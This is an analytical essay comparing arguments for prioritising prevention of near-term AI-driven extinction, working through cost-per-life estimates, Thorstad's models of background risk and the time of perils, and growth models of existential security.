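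At GiveWell's prices, saving 8.2 million lives costs between $29 billion and $45 billion. The third premise therefore holds only if cutting extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points costs less than that.

### How small and how uncertain the benefit could be

Lifland's own estimate for AI was much more favourable, at $375 per present life saved. He started from an older guess by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that an extra $100 million a year would reduce AI risk by 1%. He took this to mean a hundredth of the existing risk, assumed the spending would last 30 years, and used Toby Ord's 10% estimate of the risk. So $3 billion would reduce the risk from 10% to 9.9% and save 8 million of 8 billion people.

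Both the risk and the share of it that the money would remove could be much lower. The table keeps Lifland's $3 billion and varies the other two figures. Its last row uses 0.06%, a rough probability of extinction by 2030 derived from the LEAP experts' forecasts for rapid AI progress.

| Extinction risk before the spending | Cost per life if $3 billion removes a hundredth of it | Cost per life if it removes a thousandth |
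|---|---|---|
| 10% | $375 | $3,750 |
| 1% | $3,750 | $37,500 |
| 0.06% | $62,500 | $625,000 |

At a 10% risk, preventing extinction does at least as well as the charities in both columns. At 1%, it does about as well as they do under the hopeful assumption and much worse under the other. Someone who accepts the LEAP figure and counts only present lives should give to the charities, unless some project to reduce AI risk is far more effective than Lifland assumed.

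Jones's model is just as sensitive. In a third of his simulations, the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was very small or the spending did too little. With his other inputs at their central values, the best amount is zero if the risk is below roughly a third of 1%. It is also zero if the risk stays at 1% but the spending is a fifth as effective.

Nobody has measured how effective the spending would be. Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate of a 0.1-point reduction in risk by asking readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that differ in whatever we are uncertain about. They think it plausible that their programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of these worlds. They may well be right, but no one can observe the worlds to check. Another of Lifland's figures, $125 to $1,250 per life for existential risk in general, came from a proposed fund that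 aimed to cut risk by 0.01 points for every $100 million to $1 billion. As a reader of his essay pointed out, this was the fund's standard for accepting projects and doesn't show that any project meets it.

GiveWell says its estimates are uncertain too, but it has begun checking grants after two or three years to see how well they met its expectations. A funder can't do this for a catastrophe that never happened, since the world would look the same if the money had been wasted. Some people will also prefer the surer option even when both save the same number of lives on average. For about $37 billion, a donor could save roughly 8.2 million people through health programmes or, if extinction risk were that cheap to reduce, buy a one in a thousand chance of saving everyone. A donor who wants to be confident of helping somebody has a reason to choose the health programmes.

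The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that a low probability isn't enough reason to dismiss a risk, because the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He offers the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species. A familiar objection, called Pascal's mugging, is that anyone could then demand unlimited precautions by describing a big enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

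Price's reply works for the probability of the disaster, but a donor or researcher also needs to know how likely their own contribution is to prevent it. That probability can be tiny even when the risk is 10%. Price gives a good reason to investigate AI risk and to distrust confident dismissals of it, but he doesn't show that the next $1 million should be spent on it.

The argument from present lives also gives no special importance to extinction. If only present people count, a pandemic that kills 5 billion of them is about 61% as bad as the death of all 8.2 billion, even though humanity would recover from the pandemic. Refuges where a few thousand people could survive and rebuild would be nearly worthless, because they would save so few people now alive. Shulman and Thornley accept this and say governments should fund refuges only if voters are willing to pay for the sake of the distant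 future. They see this limit on the argument as an advantage, because a government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad might cut pensions and medical care, or pay researchers large salaries to stop working on slightly risky technologies, and voters would soon remove it.

In his reply to Lifland, Alexander doubted that such rough cost figures could settle anyone's priorities. He wrote that his own longtermism comes down to the thought that human extinction would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths". Many people probably share that thought, but anyone who relies on it, as Alexander does, is no longer counting only the people alive today.

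### The argument from order

1. Every good long-run future requires humanity to survive the next few years.
2. If one thing is necessary for another, people should secure it first.
3. Preventing near-term extinction should therefore come before improving the long-run future.

The first premise is true of any future with humans in it. Greaves allows an exception if equally sentient successors replace humanity, but few people would want to rely on it.

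The second premise is the weak one, because "first" can mean earlier in time or higher in priority. Humanity has to survive 2028 to have a good 2128, but it doesn't follow that the next dollar or hour of work should go to surviving 2028. Surviving next year also requires that no asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth. Shulman estimates that such impacts happen about once every 100 million years. Avoiding one is just as necessary as avoiding an AI catastrophe, yet nobody thinks asteroid defence should take all the money until that risk is zero. The value of more effort depends on how likely we already are to avoid the catastrophe, and on how much the effort would change that likelihood.

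Suppose humanity is 99% likely to survive, and that if it does, the future will be 10% as good as the best feasible one. Counting extinction as zero, the expected value of the future is 0.99 × 0.10, or 9.9% of the best feasible future. Eliminating the remaining extinction risk raises this to 10%, a gain of 0.1 percentage points. Leaving the risk unchanged but making the future 11% as good as the best feasible one, if humanity survives, raises the expected value to 10.89%, a gain of 0.99 percentage points, or about ten times as much. An improvement from 10% to just over 10.1% would be worth as much as making survival certain.

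If *S* is the chance of survival and *F* is how good the future is given survival, the expected value is *S* × *F*. Raising *S* by one percentage point adds *F* points of expected value, and raising *F* by one percentage point adds *S* points.

| Chance of survival | Quality of the future, given survival | Gain from one more point of survival | Gain from one more point of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
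| 99% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 |

So survival comes first only if we are further from securing it than from securing a good future, or if it is much easier to improve. MacAskill thinks survival is likely and a near-ideal future is not. He gives a more extreme example in Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025). If survival is 99% likely and the future, if we survive, would be only 1% as good as it could be, then making the future as good as possible is worth about 9,800 times as much as guaranteeing survival.

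That ratio compares complete solutions, and nobody can fully achieve either one. In practice, the choice depends on how much a given effort achieves. In the 99% example, survival work is still the better choice if improving quality by a point takes twenty times as much effort as improving survival by a point. MacAskill grants that improving quality is probably harder, and he considers this the best argument against his view. He also accepts that special obligations to people alive today, which this formula leaves out, generally favour survival.

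A better reason to put survival first is that extinction is irreversible, whereas later generations may be able to improve a mediocre world. This reason carries less weight if some arrangement made this century becomes locked in, because later generations would then lose the power to improve things. Since it depends on what people can still do later, it shifts the focus from the bare fact that survival is necessary to the question of deadlines.

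### The argument from deadlines

1. If the point of no return for an AI catastrophe comes in 2028, only work done before then can prevent it.
2. Work on the risks of the 2200s can wait, and richer, better-informed successors will do it better.
3. When one task can wait at little cost and another can't, people should do the urgent one now.
4. Preventing near-term extinction should therefore come first.

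The second premise has good support. In the 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord compares looking ahead in time to being short-sighted, because the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who works on it too early may choose the wrong risk or the wrong solution, or do something that others would have done anyway with better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research on a distant risk is worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

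Money can also be saved for work on later risks, though it would be useless if humanity died out in 2030. At a real return of 3% a year, invested funds double about every 23 years, so a dollar saved in 2027 would buy more than 160 dollars' worth of work in 2200, if the fund lasted that long.

Ord used this reasoning to argue against doing much direct research on AI risk at the time. Surveyed experts gave a median date of about 2040 for roughly human-level AI, and the most prominent researchers gave 2050, so he assumed most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. He recommended working out which problems mattered, acquiring skills and influence, and recruiting people, since an hour of recruitment might produce a hundred hours of work later. If the critical date is 2028, the same reasoning supports direct work on AI risk now, because a researcher recruited in 2027 would be unlikely to finish training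 in time.

So the argument depends on the date in its first premise, which Ord himself doubts. Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2026, reports that Ord thinks AGI could easily be more than a decade away and that AI improving itself probably won't cause an explosion in its abilities. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that there isn't enough evidence for anyone to pin down when AI will transform the world, so people have to decide how to split their effort between early and late dates. An uncertain deadline still creates some urgency. If there is a 10% chance that the deadline is in 2028, waiting until 2035 means giving up on that 10% of cases.

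A near deadline can also leave too little time for anything to work. Ord compares some research to building a skyscraper, where each storey has to be in place before the next can begin, so adding workers doesn't help much. Jones's model shows a related effect. With twenty years until the danger, the best policy is to spend 10.2% of GDP a year, which removes 76% of the removable risk. With only five years, the best policy is to spend 16.9% a year, but that removes just 44%. A project that needs ten years isn't worth working on if the deadline is two years away, however important its goal is. The third premise should therefore cover only urgent tasks that still have a reasonable chance of success.

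The main objection to this argument is that decisions that shape the long run may have to be made in the same years. Price, who argues that people should attend to short-term and long-term AI risks together, quotes Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh on how choices about technology made now can heavily constrain later ones. Suppose that in 2028 a company trains the AI system that will design all its successors. Its engineers have to make sure it won't kill anyone, but someone also has to decide whose instructions it follows, what values it has, and whether its owners can use it to seize power. If its successors inherit these choices, a wiser generation in 2200 may be unable to change them.

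Forethought's list of promising work on the quality of the future consists mostly of such decisions, including how to keep a small group from concentrating power, what values to give advanced AI, who may use resources in space, and what rights digital beings should have. If powerful AI arrives soon, much of this work is as urgent as preventing extinction. Ord asks in *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves* what only this generation or the next can do to protect the future. Preventing extinction by AI in 2028 is one such task, and preventing a permanent dictatorship might be another.

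The argument from deadlines therefore supports doing the work that can't wait first, such as preventing an AI catastrophe in 2028 before planning for an engineered plague in 2250 or settling what an ideal society would look like. It doesn't give a reason to put extinction ahead of other irreversible outcomes with the same deadline. Choosing among those requires comparing how likely and how bad each one is, and how much people can do about it.

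### What each argument assumes about timelines and future people

The argument from deadlines depends most on short timelines. If powerful AI is forty years away, Ord's advice from 2014 applies again, and training people and saving money may do more good than direct research. The argument from order doesn't depend on timelines, since survival is as necessary in 2228 as in 2028. For the same reason, it doesn't justify putting the prevention of an AI catastrophe in 2028 ahead of the prevention of a pandemic in 2050.

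The argument from present lives also depends on timelines, though less, because the people it counts grow old and die. Shulman and Thornley's 80% is for a catastrophe in 2035. If the catastrophe came in the 2090s, most of the victims would be people born after today, and those already alive would have few years left to lose. Preventing a 1% risk of extinction is therefore worth much more to people alive today if the risk falls in this decade than at the end of the century. However, they may also gain from getting advanced AI sooner.

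Only the argument from present lives works without any concern for future people, and it mainly supports spending far more than governments do now. It makes preventing extinction the top priority for the next dollar only when combined with a high estimate of the risk or some weight on future generations. One reader of Lifland's essay guessed that valuing future generations at 10 to 100 times the present one would be enough, which is far less than the astronomical values longtermists sometimes give the future.

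The argument from order depends on concern for future people, because it is based on the good future that might follow if humanity survives. The argument from deadlines also depends on that concern, though less obviously. A catastrophe in the 2200s would kill only people who have not been born yet, so someone who cares only about people alive today already has no reason to work on preventing it. The question of which risk can wait therefore matters only to someone who cares about people in both centuries.

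## How the value of preventing extinction depends on later risk

The number of future people who could live because extinction was prevented depends on how long humanity would last afterward. People who give weight to future generations often conclude that even a tiny reduction in extinction risk is worth more than any other use of money, because so many people could live later. But if an equal danger followed in the next century, and another in the century after that, most of those people would never be born.

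Thorstad made this point mathematically in 2022 and extended the argument in *High risk, low reward* (2023). He was replying to people who believe that existential risk is very high, say 20% this century, and that reducing it is therefore astronomically valuable. He grants that future people matter as much as present ones and that the best choice is the one with the highest expected value, but argues that a higher estimate of the risk tends to make reducing it less valuable.

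### The Simple Model

Thorstad starts from a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski with three assumptions. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*. Every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. Nothing after extinction has any value. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − *r*, two with probability (1 − *r*)^2, and so on, so the expected value of the whole future is

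*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)^2 + *v*(1 − *r*)^3 + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth 4*v*, or four centuries like this one. At 0.1% it is worth 999*v*.

Suppose a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. This century's risk falls from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, so the programme has a probability of *fr* of preventing extinction. If it does, humanity gets this century's value, *v*, plus the value of everything after it, *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which add up to *v*/*r*. The programme is therefore worth *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which doesn't depend on *r*.

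A programme that cuts this century's extinction risk by 10% is worth 0.1*v* whether the risk is 20% or 2% per century. At 20%, the cut lowers the risk by two percentage points, and getting through the century is worth 5*v*. At 2%, it lowers the risk by only 0.2 points, but getting through the century is worth 50*v*. The programme is ten times as likely to save humanity in the more dangerous world, but the survivors there can expect a future only a tenth as long, because they face the same 20% risk again in each later century.

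In this model, even eliminating this century's risk is worth no more than *v*. A high risk makes the work even less valuable if reductions are measured in percentage points instead of fractions of the risk. Removing one point is worth 0.01*v*/*r*, which is 0.5*v* if the risk is 2% and only 0.05*v* if it is 20%. A high risk could make the work more attractive if it made reductions easier to achieve, but the model doesn't account for how difficult they are.

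By ordinary standards, 0.1*v* is still a great deal, because it equals ten years of life for the whole world. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* (Muñoz Morán, 2023), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, counts a year of today's world as 8 billion people each living 0.85 of a year in full health. Ten such years come to 68 billion healthy years. If a 10% cut in this century's risk cost $1 trillion, each healthy year would cost about $15. GiveWell's best charities save a year of life for about $100, according to *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*.

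Thorstad's result is therefore compatible with large spending on prevention, but it undermines the claim that any reduction in risk, however small, outweighs every other good cause. In the Simple Model, cutting this century's risk by a trillionth of its size is worth less than one year of healthy life, and lifting several people out of poverty would do more good.

### If later centuries are worth more

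Future centuries may hold more people, living longer and better lives, so Thorstad also considered cases in which each century is worth more than the last. The tenth century is worth 10 times as much as the first with linear growth, 100 times as much with quadratic growth, and 1,000 times as much with cubic growth. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth the following amounts.

| Growth in value | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
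|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Linear | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* |
| Quadratic | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* |
| Cubic | 60.5*v* | 73,505*v* | about 75 million *v* |

If each century is more valuable than the one before, preventing extinction is worth more at every level of later risk. The increase is smallest when later risk is high, because humanity is then unlikely to reach the most valuable centuries, which come last.

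Cubic growth could come from settling space, since a civilisation that spreads in all directions at a fixed speed fills a volume that grows with the cube of time. Thorstad doubts that this growth would last many centuries and points out that demographers expect the population to shrink. The philosopher Christian Tarsney modelled a civilisation that expands at a tenth of the speed of light. According to the same summary, in that model, reducing existential risk did more good than a near-term project only if the extinction risk stayed below about 1.34% a century. If settlers need 1,000 years to fill each planet before moving on, the limit falls to about 0.145%.

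A large, early jump in value, instead of steady growth, could also make preventing extinction very valuable even if the risk never fell. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that a spacefaring civilisation could create enormous value every year, for example as happy digital minds, even if it destroyed itself after 10,000 years. In the Simple Model, if every century after this one were worth 1,000*v* and the risk stayed at 20% per century, a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth about 80*v*. Thorstad's growth models leave out this possibility, because even cubic growth makes the next century only eight times as valuable as this one.

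### Adding a time of perils

Thorstad thinks the best way to reconcile a high risk with astronomical value is the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose the risk is *r* in each of *N* perilous centuries and then drops permanently to a lower level, *s*. A future that starts after the peril is worth *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*, which Thorstad calls *V*_safe. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth

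*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *V*_safe.

The part before the plus sign is the extra value that humanity gets during the peril, and it cannot exceed *v*. The part after it multiplies the chance that the programme saves humanity this century by the chance of surviving the remaining perilous centuries and by the value of the safe future. This product can be very large only if the peril is short and the later risk is very low.

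In the simplest case, only one century is perilous and the formula reduces to *frv*/*s*. If the risk this century is 20%, cutting it by a tenth is worth 0.02*v*/*s*. That equals 0.1*v* if the later risk stays at 20% a century, the same as in the Simple Model. It equals 2*v* if the later risk falls to 1% a century, 20*v* at 0.1%, and 200*v* at 0.01%.

The next table adds Thorstad's figures for longer perils, again for a 10% cut in a 20% risk.

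| Later risk per century | 1 perilous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 200*v* | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

The text of both papers gives 160*v* for two perilous centuries followed by a 0.1% risk. This is a slip, because Thorstad's formula and table give 16*v*.

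*High risk, low reward* compares two people. One has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend but can expect a long and happy life afterwards, and so should do a great deal to survive the weekend. The other has a 20% chance of dying on every day of this year. This person will almost certainly die before the year ends, whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have. Thorstad thinks a long time of perils would put humanity closer to the second person's position.

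Over the range most people discuss, the later risk matters more than the length of the peril. Shortening the peril from five centuries to one makes reducing near-term extinction risk a little over twice as valuable, while lowering the later risk from 1% to 0.01% makes it about a hundred times as valuable. The length becomes decisive only when the peril lasts dozens of centuries.

### What AI in 2027 to 2029 would change

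If superintelligence arrives in the next few years, the period of greatest danger, or "time of perils", might last years instead of centuries. That would be short enough for prevention to have very high value, but how high the risk would be afterward would remain an open question. In both papers, Thorstad examines other reasons to expect the risk to fall and finds them inconclusive, but he deliberately leaves out the argument that AI could end the time of perils.

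Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction in 2027 to 2029, and a project reduces this to 9%. The project has a 1% chance of saving humanity, so it is worth 1% of the future humanity could expect after 2029. The table gives this in years of human life like today's.

| Later risk per century | Expected future after 2029 | Value of reducing the AI risk by one point |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 450 years | 4.5 years |
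| 7% | 1,400 years | 14 years |
| 1% | 10,000 years | 100 years |
| 0.1% | 100,000 years | 1,000 years |
| 0.01% | 1 million years | 10,000 years |

The project's value varies more than two-thousandfold across the rows, although its chance of success is the same in each. Reducing a 10% risk by one percentage point is worth about as much whether the risk is concentrated in three years or spread over a century. A short period of danger makes the project more valuable only if no comparable danger follows it.

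The 7% row is roughly what Ord's figures imply if AI stops being a danger and everything else stays the same, because his one-in-six estimate for all existential risks includes one in ten for AI. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) lists neglecting such background risk as one of the three mistakes. Preventing one kind of catastrophe is worth less if people are likely to die soon from another. Someone who expects misaligned AI to be dangerous for three years and engineered pandemics to be dangerous for a thousand should not count the world as safe in 2030.

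Later risk makes just as much difference for people who think the near-term risk is small. The LEAP experts' forecasts for rapid AI progress implied roughly a 0.06% chance of extinction by 2030. Eliminating that risk is worth about three months of human survival if the later risk is 20% a century, and about 600 years if it is 0.01%.

### A model that counts in years

The papers by Ord, Adamczewski and Thorstad use a century as the shortest unit of time, so they are hard to apply to a danger that may last three years or less. Muñoz Morán rebuilt the model in yearly steps and allowed the risk and the value to change over time in almost any way. He also added persistence, the number of years an action keeps the risk down.

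In his worked example, the extinction risk is 0.2229% a year for a century, or 20% in total, and 0.01% a year after that. If the universe lasts 10,000 years, halving the risk for five years is worth about 28.6 years of a world like today's. If the risk instead stayed at 0.2229% a year forever, the same action would be worth only about 2.5 years.

Muñoz Morán then compared 20 scenarios, combining four paths for the risk with five for the value. The next table shows part of his results for a much smaller action, which removes a ten-thousandth of the risk for five years. The figures are again in years of today's world. In the last column, value grows quickly and then levels off.

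| Path of the risk | Constant value | Cubic growth | Rapid growth to a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Gradual decline | 0.0005 | 0.56 | 203 |
| One time of perils | 0.009 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two times of perils | 0.007 | 44,100 | 6,990 |

If value stays constant, the action is about 18 times as valuable in a time of perils as under constant risk. With cubic growth, it is about 160,000 times as valuable, because humanity survives long enough to reach the best centuries. The top right-hand figure supports Bentham's Bulldog's point about sudden growth, since the action is worth 180 years even though the risk never falls.

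A second time of perils lowers the values by only about 18%, because humanity probably survives that one too. Muñoz Morán calls these dangerous periods great filters, and suggests that later ones might include hostile aliens or the death of the sun. Someone who believes in the time of perils can therefore accept that another will come, but an endless series of them would lower the values far more.

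In Muñoz Morán's scenario with one time of perils and constant value, an action that reduces risk for 50 years is worth ten times as much as one that reduces it for five. Extending the effect from 50 to 500 years only slightly more than doubles the action's value, because most of the danger has passed by then. He doubts that many actions reduce risk for more than 50 years, since political or technological change can undo them and someone else might have done the same thing later. This is less of a problem if the danger from AI lasts from 2027 to 2029, because a law repealed in 2031 would still have covered the whole period.

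The value of reducing risk is finite in all 20 scenarios, and Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* infers from this that a scenario with a minuscule probability can't overshadow the others. An infinite value would overshadow the others however improbable its scenario, but a large finite value can have much the same effect. A one in a million chance of the scenario with one time of perils and cubic growth contributes about 0.05 years to the expected value. That is roughly a hundred times as much as the scenario with constant risk and constant value would contribute if it were certain.

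### Is a constant risk realistic?

If the risk never falls below some fixed level, humanity is practically certain to die out eventually. The Earth may remain habitable for about a billion years, but even a constant risk of 0.01% per century gives humanity an expected future of only a million years. Humanity would need a constant risk below about two in a million per century to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting a billion years. That risk is around 100,000 times lower than the 20% that Thorstad's opponents accept for this century. Thorstad calls it a mistake to value a small cut in the total risk over such a period without noticing how safe every century would have to be.

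This is a strong objection to calculations that assume a future of a billion years, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the risk settles at a constant rate. If the risk started at 20% a century and halved every century, humanity would have about a 65% chance of surviving for as long as physically possible.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* gives reasons to doubt that extinction risk stays constant over time. The longer people live with nuclear weapons, the more likely they are to have a nuclear war at some point, whereas superintelligence can arrive at most once. Its arrival might kill everyone, but if humanity survives it, or if superintelligence turns out to be impossible, that danger may be over. Assigning the same risk to every later century would then count one danger many times.

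The other reason is that nobody knows the rate. The *Stern Review*, a British government report on the economics of climate change, used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which leaves humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought this rate was at least ten times too high. At 0.01% a year, the chance of lasting that long is about 37%. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should average the two chances of survival, which gives about 18%. Averaging the rates first would give a chance of only 0.4%. Uncertainty about the rate therefore makes a very long future much more likely than it would be at the average rate.

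### How much a small chance of lasting safety is worth

The most common reply to Thorstad uses the same reasoning to argue that the time of perils hypothesis doesn't have to be probable. Bentham's Bulldog supposes a 10% chance that humanity can ever reach a state of almost no risk, and a 10% chance that, after one catastrophe is averted, humanity survives long enough to reach it. Preventing extinction is then 100 times less valuable than if safety were guaranteed. But if the future could contain 10^52 happy people, as one of Bostrom's estimates suggests, dividing by 100 hardly matters. Thorstad's *Epistemics (Part 10)* quotes a similar argument from the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation.

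Thorstad replies that it matters which version of the hypothesis is given the 1% probability. In one version, the risk drops ten-thousandfold within two centuries and never rises again. In another, it drops just as far but occasionally returns to today's level. The second version supports his opponents' case much less. He finds it more plausible, unless superintelligent AI changes how risk develops, because people will keep inventing dangerous technologies and choosing reckless leaders.

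The table shows how much the value of preventing extinction depends on later risk, using the case of one perilous century with a 20% risk and a 10% cut to that risk. Each row assigns a probability that the later risk falls and assumes that it otherwise stays at 20%. In the flare-ups column, the risk is 20% in every tenth century and 0.01% in each of the others.

| Probability that the risk falls | Falls to 0.01%, with flare-ups | Falls to 0.01% for good | Falls to one in a million for good |
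|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5*v* | 100*v* | 10,000*v* |
| 10% | 0.2*v* | 20*v* | 2,000*v* |
| 1% | 0.1*v* | 2*v* | 200*v* |
| 0.001% | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.3*v* |

Chappell and Bentham's Bulldog are right that Thorstad can't refute the claim that preventing extinction has astronomical value merely by showing that lasting safety is unproven or unlikely. A 1% chance of lasting safety can multiply the value of prevention by 20 or by 2,000. But Thorstad is right that the safety has to last. Someone who is 50% confident that risk will fall but still flare up at times should value prevention less than someone who sees a 1% chance that risk will fall permanently.

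Shulman (2022), in *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'*, thought it more than 50% likely that civilisation would reach a robust state of permanent safety, while *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests 5 or 10%. Thorstad objects that his critics often give a probability in place of evidence. He argues that few quantities in nature rise sharply, fall almost to zero and then stay there for ever, so he would start with a probability below one in a million and raise it only if someone gave him a good argument.

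That starting point seems too low. This path is odd mostly because risk rises sharply, and anyone who accepts a 20% risk this century already believes in that rise. What happens after the rise is uncertain, and it would also be strange for risk to stay at 20% for hundreds of centuries.

Bernard's *Charting the precipice* (2023), a companion report from Rethink Priorities, tries to list every premise that must be true for AI to end the time of perils and make preventing extinction overwhelmingly valuable, and it identifies 18. If the premises were independent and each had a 75% chance of being true, the chance that all 18 were true would be 0.56%. That chance would be about 0.0004% at 50% each and 15% at 90% each. Bernard stresses that these figures are illustrative, that some premises may be unnecessary, and that many tend to be true or false together. He concludes that a low probability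 is reasonable, and that people who rely on this argument alone must be willing to act on chances below 1%.

Only five of the 18 premises concern whether aligned AI would make the risk low and keep it low. If each is 75% likely and independent of the others, as before, there is a 24% chance that all five hold. Most of the other premises concern whether the present danger is real, whether future lives will be good and how much they count morally. Someone who already accepts those premises should therefore give lasting safety a much higher probability than the product of all 18.

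A long, safe future would also raise the value of work other than preventing extinction this century. Suppose this century's risk is 20% and the later risk is 1%, which makes the future worth 80*v*. Eliminating this century's risk would add 20*v*. Permanently halving the later risk would add 80*v*, and so would making every century twice as good. Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today could still reduce risk millions of years from now, though locked-in decisions about the first superintelligent systems might last that long.

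## Would risk stay low after humanity survives advanced AI?

If humanity survived the arrival of advanced AI, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases would still exist, and people could still build more dangerous AI systems. Preventing an AI catastrophe in 2028 has enormous long-run value only if something also lowers the later risk. The usual candidates are wiser institutions, greater wealth, settlement of other planets, and AI that guards against the remaining dangers.

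### What existential security requires

Toby Ord calls lasting safety existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". The essay *What is existential security* explains that risk must keep falling, on average, or settle at an extremely low level, though it doesn't have to reach zero. *Existential security*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site about doing the most good, divides Ord's path into two steps. Humanity first gets through its most pressing dangers, then makes later failure virtually impossible. Preventing an AI catastrophe in 2028 would accomplish part of the first step.

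Thorstad, commenting on an online summary of the 2022 paper, wrote that in most models humanity has a chance of lasting forever only if risk keeps falling exponentially or faster. A slower fall would be enough for most purposes. If the risk is 1% in the first century, 1/2 of 1% in the second, 1/3 of 1% in the third, and so on, humanity is certain to die out eventually but has about an 85% chance of lasting a billion years.

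The size of the drop in risk is harder to explain than its speed. Someone who puts the risk at 20% this century and expects it to fall to 0.01% per century has to explain what would make the world 2,000 times safer.

### Wiser people and better institutions

Carl Sagan thought the danger came from gaining power faster than wisdom. Ord develops this idea by treating humanity as a single, very young agent that will mature by acquiring virtues such as prudence, patience and unity. A group can have virtues that most of its members lack. For example, a pension fund can plan fifty years ahead for people who rarely plan that far themselves.

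Thorstad objects that neither of them explains why such growth should come soon or how much it would reduce the risk, and he tries to work this out for two of the virtues. A more united humanity would weigh everyone's interests instead of one nation's. But many countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a united humanity would consider at most twenty times as many people as one of these countries does. Even if risk fell in proportion, it would go from 20% to 1% a century, which is still a hundred times too high. As for patience, some governments have appointed commissioners or citizens' assemblies to speak for future generations, and these have increased attention to climate change. But Thorstad doubts that voters would tolerate a government far more patient than they are.

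The twentyfold limit accounts only for how much more a united humanity would care about survival, and leaves out the danger created by disunity itself. Two countries that both badly want to survive may still rush to build unsafe AI because each fears the other will build it first. A single government over both would not have that fear, so unity could reduce risk by much more than a factor of twenty. Thorstad's claim that no current trend leads to that kind of unity is more convincing. One commenter on his summary thought people could probably build institutions stable enough to correct their own errors indefinitely, but considered this far out of reach at present.

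### Wealth that pays for safety

Thorstad considers an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, published in 2020, probably the best argument for the time of perils. In the model, some workers produce consumer goods and others produce safety, and each group's output depends on its size and its technology. The hazard rate is

*k* × *C*^*ε* / *H*^*β*.

Here *C* is the amount people consume, *H* is the output of safety work, such as vaccines or reforestation, and the constant *k* sets the overall level of risk. Risk rises by roughly *ε*% when consumption grows by 1%, and falls by roughly *β*% when safety output grows by 1%. If *ε* and *β* are both 1, a society that doubles its consumption and quadruples its safety output halves its risk.

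Rich people gain less from extra consumption than poor people do, and they have more to lose by dying. As a society grows richer, it therefore becomes worthwhile to move workers from making consumer goods to improving safety. Risk rises while people are poor enough to accept danger in exchange for growth, then later falls towards zero. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve and have proposed a similar one for pollution.

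Thorstad mainly objects that consumption causes little of the risk that worries people most. Burning fuel warms the climate, but the dangers of AI and engineered disease grow with technology, which improves both sectors of the model at once. Safety research can also be dangerous. People could use a machine for deflecting asteroids to steer one towards the Earth, so Ord thinks developing such machines would be a bad idea. Finally, Aschenbrenner's result depends on societies spending the best possible amount on safety. In practice, each country would rather leave the expense to others, and politicians think about the next election.

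Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt the model and believe the new version withstands Thorstad's criticism. The hazard rate is now

*k* × *A*^*a* × *x*^*b*.

*A* is the level of technology, which also sets the maximum that people could consume, and *x* is the share of that maximum they do consume. They give up the rest through safety spending and bans on dangerous technology. Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is 2. If technology doubles and policy stays the same, the risk doubles. If people also halve *x*, they consume as much as before and the risk falls to half its original level. So technology raises risk directly, but a society can use its gains from technology to reduce risk by more than the technology raised it.

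In this model, humanity has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of one more dollar by more than half. Trammell and Aschenbrenner work through an example that meets this condition, with technology improving by 2% a year. In that example, the risk is about 0.1% a year today, peaks around the middle of this century and then declines, which gives humanity about a 65% chance of never suffering a man-made existential catastrophe.

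But the decline is slow. Their formula for the long-run rate gives 0.4% a year for these inputs, so the risk takes about 170 years to halve and would not reach 0.01% a century until about 1,800 years after the peak. They chose several of the inputs for a clear illustration, so these dates aren't forecasts. Still, a time of perils that long would give little reason to single out the years before 2030. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the risk would halve about every 12 years after its peak, according to the same formula. Greater wealth could therefore bring safety within a lifetime, but probably only if AI helped.

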